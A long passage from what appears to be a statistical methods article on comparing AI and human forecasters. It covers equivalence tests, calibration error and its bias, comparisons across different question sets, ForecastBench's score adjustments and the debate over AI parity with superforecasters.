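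The Metaculus report for the second quarter of 2025 gives the results up to that quarter. Wilson's analysis gives a p-value for summer 2026, and the standard error and interval in the last row are approximate values derived from it.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 | 14 |
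| Second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 (99 questions) | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 3.2 | 9 |

In the fourth quarter of 2024, the difference between bots and professionals was not significant, but that did not show they were equally good. The bots lost by 17.7 points in the next season and by 20.03 in the one after. Metaculus notes that the true gap could have been about −15 throughout the first four seasons, since all four intervals contain that value.

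An equivalence test can provide evidence that two forecasters are about equally accurate. Its null hypothesis is that the gap between them is at least as large as some margin, rather than the usual null hypothesis that there is no gap.

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the difference.
3. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin.

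The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the two teams pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 3. The summer gap was closer to zero, but its 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, which fails at both margins. The spring result is therefore stronger evidence that the teams are close, even though Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for summer and a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives a combined gap of −1.0, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6. The margins of 3 and 5 points are only illustrations, since a real test needs a margin chosen before the scores are known.

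The interval was narrow in spring because the standard deviation of the per-question scores fell from about 42 points to 18. Spring had only six more questions than the second quarter of 2025. One likely reason for the fall is that the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals', since smaller disagreements produce less noise. The professionals still did better on 64% of the spring questions, and a sign test on that share would give a p-value below 0.01. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal.

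A difference can also be significant and too small to matter. If the 3,000 questions in the running example are independent, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from 0.0023 to 0.0077. Model A is then significantly better than B, and the two are equivalent within a margin of 0.01. With a design effect of 4, the interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0104, and the data are inconclusive on both points.

An equivalence test needs about as many questions as an ordinary significance test. If two models are exactly equal, the test has 80% power when the margin is about 2.9 standard errors. With 3,000 questions, that margin is 0.0048 if the questions are independent, or 0.0096 with a design effect of 4.

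### Why significant results from small samples overstate the gap

With a design effect of 4, an observed gap must exceed 0.0064 to be significant. If A's true lead is 0.005, every significant result in A's favour overstates it by more than a quarter. The estimate is right on average over all possible results, but the significant ones are a biased selection, and the bias grows as power falls.

| True gap | Design effect | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration |
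|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 86% | 0.0054 | 1.1 times |
| 0.005 | 4 | 33% | 0.0086 | 1.7 times |
| 0.002 | 1 | 23% | 0.0042 | 2.1 times |
| 0.002 | 4 | 9% | 0.0079 | 4.0 times |

In the last row, about one significant result in 18 would also favour the worse model. A developer who adopts a new prompt because it beat the old one by a statistically significant 0.008 could find an improvement of only 0.002 on the next few thousand questions, even if the model and the type of question stay the same.

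Requiring a smaller p-value does not correct this overestimate, because only larger observed gaps then count as significant. Testing the winner again on new questions helps if the analyst estimates the gap from those questions alone. The analyst should also avoid using the first estimate to decide how many new questions are needed. If the test is planned to detect an improvement of 0.008 and the true improvement is 0.002, it will have a sixteenth of the questions it needs.

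## Testing whether one model is better calibrated than another

Model A's lead of 0.005 could come from better calibration, better discrimination or both. A developer would want to know which, because a simple correction can often repair poor calibration, while poor discrimination means the model's forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Testing calibration on its own is harder than testing the Brier score, because the usual measure of calibration error is noisy and biased upward.

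### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is made up of three parts. Group the N questions by forecast, so that group k has nₖ questions with the forecast fₖ. Let oₖ be the share of them that resolve yes, and ō the share of all questions that do, known as the base rate. Then

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)².

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for two models that answered the same questions. The second, squared calibration error, measures the gap between the model's probabilities and how often the events happened. The last, discrimination, lowers the score when the frequency of events differs widely between groups.

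Here are three invented forecasters on 3,000 questions, half of which resolve yes. Models C and D each use two forecasts equally often.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | How often the events happen | Uncertainty | Calibration error (squared) | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30% and 70% | 30% and 70% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Model D | 10% and 90% | 25% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |
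| Always the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

C and D have the same Brier score, but C is perfectly calibrated and D is badly overconfident. D is still better at separating the events that happen from those that don't. Recalibrating C would not improve its score, but if D's developer learned from earlier questions to turn 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%, D would score 0.1875 and beat C.

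A forecaster that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish events that will happen from events that won't. *Calibeating* (2022) illustrates this with rain that falls every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a Brier score of 0.25.

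Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply Murphy's formula to an agent's edge over the market price. The uncertainty term cancels, so the edge equals the agent's gain in discrimination plus its reduction in calibration error, both relative to the market. The formula is exact only if all forecasts in a group are identical. Siegert (2013) points out in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that the parts no longer add up exactly when an analyst groups different forecasts together, such as everything between 60% and 70%.

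### Expected calibration error and its bias

Most papers on language models report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened:

ECE = Σ(n_b/N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of yes outcomes in bin b|.

An ECE of 0.05 means that the forecasts in a bin differ from the observed frequency by five percentage points on average. Model D's ECE would be 0.15.

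Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model with different scoring rules as the reward. On 965 questions, the copies trained on the logarithmic score and the Brier score had almost equal Brier scores (0.1653 and 0.1648, respectively) but ECEs of 0.043 and 0.057. This looks like the difference between C and D on a smaller scale, but an ECE gap of this size can also arise by chance.

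Chance raises the ECE because gaps in either direction count as positive. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 3,000 forecasts, with 300 in each of ten bins. In the bin around 45%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points. In the bin around 5%, the average gap is 1.0 point. Across all ten bins, the model's expected ECE is 0.018 rather than zero.

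| Bins | Questions per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, independent questions | With a design effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 150 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.057 | 0.114 |

Using more bins leaves fewer questions in each, which makes the gaps due to chance larger. Too few bins hide real errors, because forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low in the same bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a similar cancellation between well-covered and sparsely covered kinds of data.

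Correlated outcomes add to the bias, because one surprising event can raise or lower the observed frequency in a whole bin. The relevant design effect is for forecast minus outcome. It is probably larger than the design effect for score differences, because subtracting one model's score from another's cancels luck that both models share.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the bias also differs between models. A perfectly calibrated model that made 1,500 forecasts near 5% and 1,500 near 95% would have an expected ECE of 0.004. It would appear better calibrated than the evenly spread model by 0.014, though both are perfectly calibrated.

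*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120. A perfectly calibrated model with the same number of forecasts in each bin would have an ECE of about 0.058 on average. Claude's ECE is more than four standard deviations above that, so Claude is miscalibrated if the questions are independent, but chance could account for a large part of the 0.120.

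### Correcting the bias

In the squared calibration error from Murphy's formula, each bin's squared gap is too large by about o(1 − o)/(n − 1), where o is the share of yes outcomes among the bin's n questions. The analyst corrects for this by subtracting that amount from each bin's squared gap before averaging. With ten bins of 300 questions each, the total correction is about 0.0006. Discrimination needs nearly the same correction, since noise in the frequencies makes the bins look more different than they are.

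Siegert tried this correction, which Ferro and Fricker proposed in 2012, on simulated forecasts with a true calibration error of 0.034. Over 100 samples of 250 forecasts, the uncorrected estimate was 0.0032 too high on average and the corrected one 0.0012 too low. The standard deviation between samples was about 0.012 for both, so the correction did not reduce the noise. A corrected estimate can also be negative, which means the gaps were smaller than chance would normally produce.

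Corrections to the ECE itself are only approximate. One, described in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), treats each bin's frequency as a draw from a normal distribution around the observed value, calculates how much this noise would inflate the ECE, and subtracts that amount. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the ECE's upward bias is largest for well-calibrated models. Among the methods it describes as practical, a corrected ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin had the least bias when calibration was perfect.

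*V-ECE* (2026) uses one part of the data to estimate how the forecasts should change, and the rest to measure how much the change helps. A poor estimate can then only make the calibration error look smaller.

### Tests for a single model

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes consistency resampling, which tests calibration directly by simulating it. In each round, the computer draws a new outcome for every question, using the model's forecast as the probability, and recalculates the ECE. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of simulated ECEs at least as large as the real one. The ECE's bias doesn't invalidate the test because it affects the simulated values too. However, the outcomes are drawn independently, so the test doesn't account for correlation between questions.

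The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that needs no bins. If a forecast f is calibrated, its expected Brier score is f(1 − f). The test compares the actual total with the expected one:

z = Σ(y − f)(1 − 2f) / √Σ(1 − 2f)²f(1 − f).

A large positive z means the model scored worse than its own forecasts implied, usually because it was overconfident, while a large negative z means it scored better than they implied, so its forecasts were too cautious.

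A logistic regression gives more detail. It models the log-odds of a yes as

intercept + slope × log-odds of the forecast,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 indicates forecasts that are too extreme, and a slope above 1 forecasts that are too close to 50%. With a slope near 1, a positive intercept means that the forecasts are too low overall. The standard test checks both values together.

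The table applies both tests to three miscalibrated models, each with 3,000 independent questions split equally between two forecasts.

| Forecasts | How often the events happen | Spiegelhalter's z | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% (model D) | 25% and 75% | 27 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% and 70% | 20% and 80% | −12 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10% and 90% | 15% and 95% | 0 | 0.60 | 1.06 |

In the last row, every forecast is five percentage points too low, but Spiegelhalter's test misses the error. The extra events make the 10% forecasts score worse than expected and the 90% forecasts score better, and the two effects cancel. The regression detects the error through its intercept. However, because it fits a straight line, it can miss a model that is overconfident near 100% and underconfident near 70%. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the analyst must set a floor and a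 ceiling in advance. Both tests need clustered standard errors when questions are related.

### Letting the data choose the bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows such diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagram changed drastically depending on whether the forecasts were grouped into 9, 10 or 11 bins.

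Their alternative uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher forecasts should not go with lower event frequencies. It works as follows:

1. Sort the questions by forecast and write down the outcomes as 0s and 1s.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two and replace both with their average.
3. Continue, merging whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

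For example, suppose forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Each run of equal values acts as a bin, and the analyst has no settings to choose.

The recalibrated forecasts also give a version of Murphy's split of the Brier score that always adds up exactly. The calibration error is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated one, here 0.188 − 0.100 = 0.088. Discrimination is the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate minus the recalibrated score, here 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140.

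In Niamey, the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the base rate. Splitting the score into discrimination and calibration error shows that poor calibration was the reason. The ensemble's discrimination, 0.044, was better than that of two of the other three methods, but its calibration error was 0.066, against 0.022 or less for all three.

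Dimitriadis and colleagues add bands around the diagonal that show how far a calibrated model's curve would stray by chance, assuming the questions are independent. Their method removes the need to choose bins, but the estimated calibration error is still biased upward. Even a perfectly calibrated model would usually get a positive value, because the curve is fitted to the same outcomes it is judged on. Five questions are too few to detect a calibration error of 0.088.

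### Comparing two models

Testing each model separately and comparing the p-values does not work. Suppose Spiegelhalter's z is 2.2 for one model (p = 0.03) and 1.7 for another (p = 0.09). Only the first model is significantly miscalibrated, but if the chance errors are unrelated and equally large, the difference between the models is only about 0.35 standard errors (p = 0.72). Separate p-values also depend on how many questions each model answered and how extreme its forecasts were.

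A forecaster can pass a calibration test that a more accurate forecaster fails. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two forecasts of how much a US share-index future would fluctuate. The significantly more accurate forecast failed a calibration test with a p-value of 0.001, while the other passed with 0.991. The more accurate forecast had slightly worse calibration but much more discrimination.

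What a comparison needs is an interval for the difference in calibration error:

1. Before seeing the outcomes, choose the measure, the bins and the bias correction. The squared calibration error with ten bins is a reasonable choice.
2. Calculate it for both models on all the questions and take the difference.
3. Redraw whole clusters, keeping both models' forecasts together, and recalculate the difference. Repeat 10,000 times.
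4. The average redrawn difference minus the original one estimates the bias. Subtract this from the original difference.
5. Report the corrected difference, with an interval of 1.96 standard deviations of the redrawn differences on either side.

Step 4 works because redrawing adds about as much chance error as the original sample contained. Because the correction redraws clusters, it also allows for correlated outcomes, unlike the formula for independent questions. Taking the middle 95% of the redrawn differences without the correction would count the bias twice.

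Suppose 40% of the 3,000 questions in the running example resolve yes, and the scores of models A and B split like this.

| | Uncertainty | Calibration error (squared) | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.150 |
| Model B | 0.240 | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.155 |

A leads because it discriminates better, though B appears better calibrated. Each calibration error is too high by about 0.0005, but this bias cancels in the difference. If the redrawn differences have a standard deviation of 0.0011, which is realistic for independent questions, the interval for the difference of 0.002 runs from −0.0002 to 0.0042. So A is significantly more accurate, but we can't tell from these data which model is better calibrated. With a design effect of 4, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

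As an alternative, Dimitriadis and Puke propose formal tests of equal calibration error and equal discrimination. They recalibrate each forecast with a linear regression of outcomes on forecasts instead of an isotonic curve, which they consider prone to overfitting and hard to handle in a significance test. Their tests account for the uncertainty in the fitted line as well as in the average score. In their simulations, the tests detected differences more often than a test of overall scores when the forecasters differed only in calibration or only in discrimination. When they applied the tests to US inflation forecasts, they found that professionals had significantly better discrimination than consumers, although the overall scores usually didn't differ significantly.

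### Why calibration takes more questions

The ECE depends on forecast minus outcome, which has a standard deviation of about 0.39 per question in the running example, compared with 0.09 for the score difference. Pairing removes less of this noise than it does for scores, because two models' forecasts for the same question often fall in different bins, where the outcome can raise one model's error and lower the other's.

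If the chance errors in the two ECEs were unrelated, detecting a difference of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 6,000 independent questions, and detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 23,000. By comparison, about 2,500 questions are enough to detect a Brier score difference of 0.005. The calibration test needs fewer questions if both models make similar errors on the same questions, because some of the noise cancels.

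A difference of 0.01 in ECE can look large on a leaderboard but have little effect on accuracy. If one model's probabilities are off by three percentage points everywhere and another's by four, the extra miscalibration adds only 0.0007 to the second model's Brier score.

### Recent comparisons of language models

Published comparisons often report calibration errors to three decimals without an estimate of their uncertainty. The table shows four such comparisons, along with the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are evenly spread over ten bins. An even spread gives close to the highest expected ECE, so the true value could be lower.

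| Source | Questions | Reported ECEs | Expected ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | 1,367 events with 72,136 yes/no markets | 0.041, 0.042 and 0.043 for the best three of five highlighted models | 0.004 if all markets are independent, 0.027 if only events are |
| Turtel and colleagues | 965 | 0.043 and 0.057 | 0.032 |
| Nel | 300 | 0.120 for the best model | 0.058 |
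| Wang and colleagues | 287 | 0.058 and 0.110 | 0.059 |

None of the four gives an interval for its calibration errors. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives bootstrap intervals for its Brier scores and betting returns. It ranks Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok-4 first, second and third on calibration, but each differs from the next by only 0.001, so the order means very little. The market price had an ECE of 0.069, and the larger gap between it and the three models may well be real, but confirming that would require resampling whole events.

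Turtel and colleagues bootstrapped only the Brier scores, but they also repeated the training with different random seeds. The ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 across three models trained on the logarithmic score, and from 0.059 to 0.073 across three trained on the Brier score. The spread within the first group is more than twice the 0.013 gap between the original two models. Which model was best calibrated also changed when they scored a single forecast per question, or the median of five, instead of pooling all five.

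On FABench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, which is about what a perfectly calibrated model could get with so few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly the same accuracy but an ECE of 0.110. Correcting for the bias in ECE would probably widen this gap, because the bias is larger for the better-calibrated model. However, all the forecasts share one date, so a surprise that affected many questions could explain part of the gap.

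A misread prompt can distort a calibration comparison more than any of the problems above. Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the probability of yes, but GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once. Among its 104 forecasts above 90%, only 34% of the events happened, yet its yes/no answers at that level of confidence were right about 72% of the time. Both figures can be true only if the model often answered no and then gave its confidence in that answer instead of the probability of yes, which makes its ECE weak evidence about its calibration.

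*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training a small model to search for evidence reduced its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128 on a test set of 265 questions. But the untrained model answered only 79% of the questions and the trained one answered nearly all of them, so part of the improvement could come from the difference in questions.

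## Comparing models that answered different questions

The paired test on models A and B works because both answered the same 3,000 questions. Live benchmarks soon lose that overlap. ForecastBench adds new questions every two weeks, and a model can't forecast the old ones once they have resolved. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has no questions in common with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024.

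Models also differ in which of their questions have resolved. After two months, a new model has results only for short-range questions, while an older one also has results for its 180-day forecasts. Early results skew toward yes, because a question about whether something will happen by December can resolve yes in March but usually can't resolve no until December. Some forecasts are missing because a model refused to answer or its run crashed.

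It matters which questions each model answered, because scores depend far more on the question than on the model. In a comparison of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Human forecasters' average Brier scores also depend on which events they choose to forecast, as *An IRT forecasting model* notes.

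### How raw averages can reverse the order

Suppose B answered questions 1 to 4, and A, a later release, answered questions 3 to 6. The table gives expected Brier scores, so luck does not affect them. A's expected score is better than B's by 0.02 on every question.

| Question | Model B | Model A | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | – | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | – | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
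| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | – | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 6 | – | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.17 | – |

B's raw average is better by 0.07 because A's questions were harder. Adding more questions would not correct this. With 3,000 questions of each kind, the difference in raw averages would be statistically significant but would still favor B, the worse model.

The simplest remedy is to compare the models only on questions 3 and 4, which both answered. A averages 0.13 on these and B averages 0.15, which gives the correct gap. But this discards half of each model's results. If A and B had each answered 3,000 questions but shared only 600, the standard error of the score difference would rise from 0.0016 to 0.0037, and A's lead of 0.005 would have a p-value of 0.17. The result would also apply only to the kinds of questions both models answered.

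### Estimating question effects

A regression can use more of the data. It models each score as

score = model effect + question effect + chance error,

and finds the effects that fit all the scores best. A low model effect means an accurate model, and a high question effect means a hard question.

With only two models, the regression adds nothing to the paired comparison. Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 each have only one score, which the question's effect can fit exactly, so only questions 3 and 4 affect the estimated gap between the models. The regression becomes useful when other models have answered questions from both sets. If model C answered all six questions, the regression could compare A with C on the later questions and B with C on the earlier ones.

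Without any such connection, the gap is impossible to estimate, because one could add 0.05 to the effect of every model in one group, subtract 0.05 from the effects of all its questions, and get an equally good fit. Even with good overlap, only differences between model effects are meaningful, so someone has to choose a zero point. Metaculus's leaderboard of AI models uses GPT-4o as the zero point for its skill score, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

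Comparing models A and B indirectly, through a third model C, is less precise than comparing them on the same questions. If A and C share 3,000 new questions, B and C share 3,000 old ones, and both sets of score differences have a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 0.0023, because the variances of the two comparisons add. A's lead is then 2.2 standard errors, instead of the 3.0 it would be if A and B shared 3,000 questions. Each further comparison in the chain adds about the same amount of variance.

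The regression assumes that a hard question is equally hard for every model. This assumption fails if A is better at elections and B at share prices. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, relaxes it by also estimating how sharply each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones.

The regression also assumes that the connecting models keep the same skill. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so its scores on recent questions may get worse. The regression would attribute that decline to harder questions and overrate newer models. This is presumably why ForecastBench stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, a rule that Dominus describes.

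A bootstrap has to repeat the whole regression in every redraw. The analyst draws questions, or whole clusters, with every model's scores attached, estimates all the effects again and records the gap between A and B. Estimating the question effects only once, then subtracting them and resampling the adjusted scores, would leave out the chance error in those estimates.

In the example with model C, each question effect is estimated from only two scores, one of which is A's or B's. Subtracting the question effect therefore removes half of the variation that the bootstrap should measure. As a result, the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.0012 instead of 0.0023, and A's lead appears to be 4.3 standard errors. The problem shrinks when many models answer each question, but it remains serious if only a few of them answered both old and new questions.

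### Subtracting the market's score or the other forecasters' scores

On market questions, the market price can serve as a baseline for each model. In the small example, the market price scores 0.09 on average on B's questions and 0.18 on A's. B is 0.01 worse than the market and A is 0.01 better, so the estimated gap is the correct 0.02, even if the two models share no questions. If each model's difference from the market has a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard error for 3,000 questions each is again 0.0023. Pairing A and B directly is more precise only if they share more than half of their questions.

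The method assumes that the market is equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. A thinly traded play-money market may be easier to beat than a busy one. Dataset questions have no market price, so they need a different method.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't affect the ranking of models that answered the same questions, because it changes every model's score on a question by the same amount. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. The paper also shows that subtracting the market's score before running the regression makes no difference, because the question effects absorb it.

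Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with the others who answered the same question. On a yes/no question, it is 100 times the difference between the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and the average of the others' logarithms. If forecaster A gave the actual outcome 70% and two others gave it 60% and 50%, A's peer score is about +25. If the others gave it 80% and 75%, A's score is about −10, although A's forecast and the outcome are the same. Average peer scores are therefore comparable across question sets only if the other forecasters are equally strong in each.

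### Missing forecasts

Leaving out missing forecasts is harmless if they are missing at random, but a forecaster that chooses which questions to skip can improve its raw average without being more skilled. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that, to improve its average, a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability is between p and 1 − p, even when it knows that probability exactly. Model A, with a score of 0.150, should therefore skip questions with probabilities between 18% and 82%. Any forecast between 39% and 61% would make A's average worse however the question resolved.

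ForecastBench fills missing forecasts with 50% and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. A filled-in forecast scores 0.25, so if A missed a random 5% of its questions, its raw score would rise from 0.150 to 0.155 and its lead over B would disappear. The score would rise less if the missing questions were hard, since A might have scored close to 0.25 on those anyway.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a gentler rule for human forecasters who joined a question late, which gave them the median score of the other forecasters in their group for the days they missed. This helps weak forecasters and hurts strong ones. The researchers then rescaled the scores for each question and day to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling corrects for difficulty, but it can make a tiny lead on a question where everyone nearly agrees count as much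 as a large lead elsewhere.

When the ranking of two models changes with the filling rule, it is safer to go back to the questions that both answered.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench combines two of these methods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for each question:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − question difficulty + average difficulty.

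The Tournament board measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the platform's price on the day the forecasts were due, and the difficulty of a dataset question by its question effect in a regression. The Baseline board uses the regression for both types. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the latest market price is a suitable reference for entrants with tools, but not for models without them.

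The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters, whose true skill is known. Dominus reports the results from its methodology addendum. The last column gives the typical error (root mean square) in a forecaster's position that each correlation would imply among 100 forecasters.

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill | Typical error in position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 places |
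| Peer score | 0.81 | 18 places |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 | 19 places |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 | 24 places |

In some of the simulations, how hard a question was for the market was a poor guide to how hard it was for the forecasters. The adjusted score was the best of the four, but a forecaster's rank could still easily be off by a dozen places.

New models wait 50 days to join the main leaderboard because Bastani and colleagues found that it takes about that long to estimate performance reliably. According to Dominus, the institute's analysis shows that the correlation for market rankings levels off at 0.8 to 0.9, with about 70% of the top quarter still in it after 50 days. The preliminary board requires only 225 resolved dataset questions, so models can appear on it after about ten days.

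### Why the superforecasters' index fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty in the formula above. ForecastBench adds this average, C, back to the adjusted score before converting it:

index = (1 − √(C + difference from the market)) × 100.

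On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their difference from the market is −0.0173. C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, including those the superforecasters never saw.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score (C) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
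| Sum of the two | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

C rose by 37% because the newly resolved questions had been harder for the market. This doesn't affect the ranking by market score on any one day, since C is the same for everyone. But comparisons across dates can be very misleading. In August, the top AI system, from Cassi AI, had a market index of 76.6, which was one point above the superforecasters' index on the same day but almost four points below their index in April.

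The same difference in Brier score also produces a smaller gap in index points when C is higher. Dominus recommends quoting the difference from the market directly, along with the index of an entrant that copies the price in its prompt (70.9 in August). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that averaging a market index and a dataset index can rank models differently from averaging the underlying Brier scores.

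### Does an edge over the market depend on difficulty?

If forecasters do better relative to the market on hard questions, subtracting the market's score favours forecasters who answered more hard questions. One of Dominus's two checks for this was a regression, in which a rise of 0.10 in the market's Brier score was associated with a rise of only 0.067 in the average forecaster's.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the market's score on a question depends partly on luck. Suppose the market says 90% and a more cautious forecaster says 80%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.01 and the forecaster 0.04. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.64. The forecaster's score rises only three quarters as much as the market's between the two outcomes, although the question is equally difficult either way.

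The second check avoids this problem by sorting 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%, and the spread between the extreme groups was 0.035. Among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the market, the spread was 0.013. Both spreads are larger than A's lead of 0.005, so two similar models with very different mixes of questions could be ranked in the wrong order.

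Compared with the full pool, the superforecasters had a larger share of questions with middling prices and a smaller share that were almost settled. The effect on their difference from the market nearly cancels, and correcting for the mixture changes that difference only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In its July 2026 report on parity, the Forecasting Research Institute gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

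The institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also said the results could change as more questions resolve. Finally, it noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which it considers more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later that month, objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters who made them worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. In an earlier post, Good Judgment also pointed out that developers now know the dataset templates and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters were seeing them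 for the first time.

The age of the human forecasts matters because the humans and the newer systems answered different questions. The human scores are still correct, since each forecast was scored against what happened. On market questions, the comparison assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. On dataset questions, it depends on a chain of intermediate models, and any decline in those models as they aged would make the newer systems look better than they are. No adjustment can resolve the objection about teamwork, because none can show how well teams would have done.

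The market half of the comparison is also very imprecise. Dominus reports Cassi's difference from the market as −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, and gives the superforecasters' interval as −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi is ahead by 0.0047, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters'. A gap at either end would be larger than a year of AI improvement at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated, and an equivalence test would pass only with a margin above about 0.025.

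Good Judgment again raised the issue of copying market prices, citing a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, and the Federal Reserve has just eight scheduled meetings a year.

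The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and a search in early December found no published results from it. Good Judgment expects the round to "merely reset the clock" if the design stays the same. Alexander (2026), who had talked to people at the institute, wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans, but its ForecastBench evidence was still the July post.

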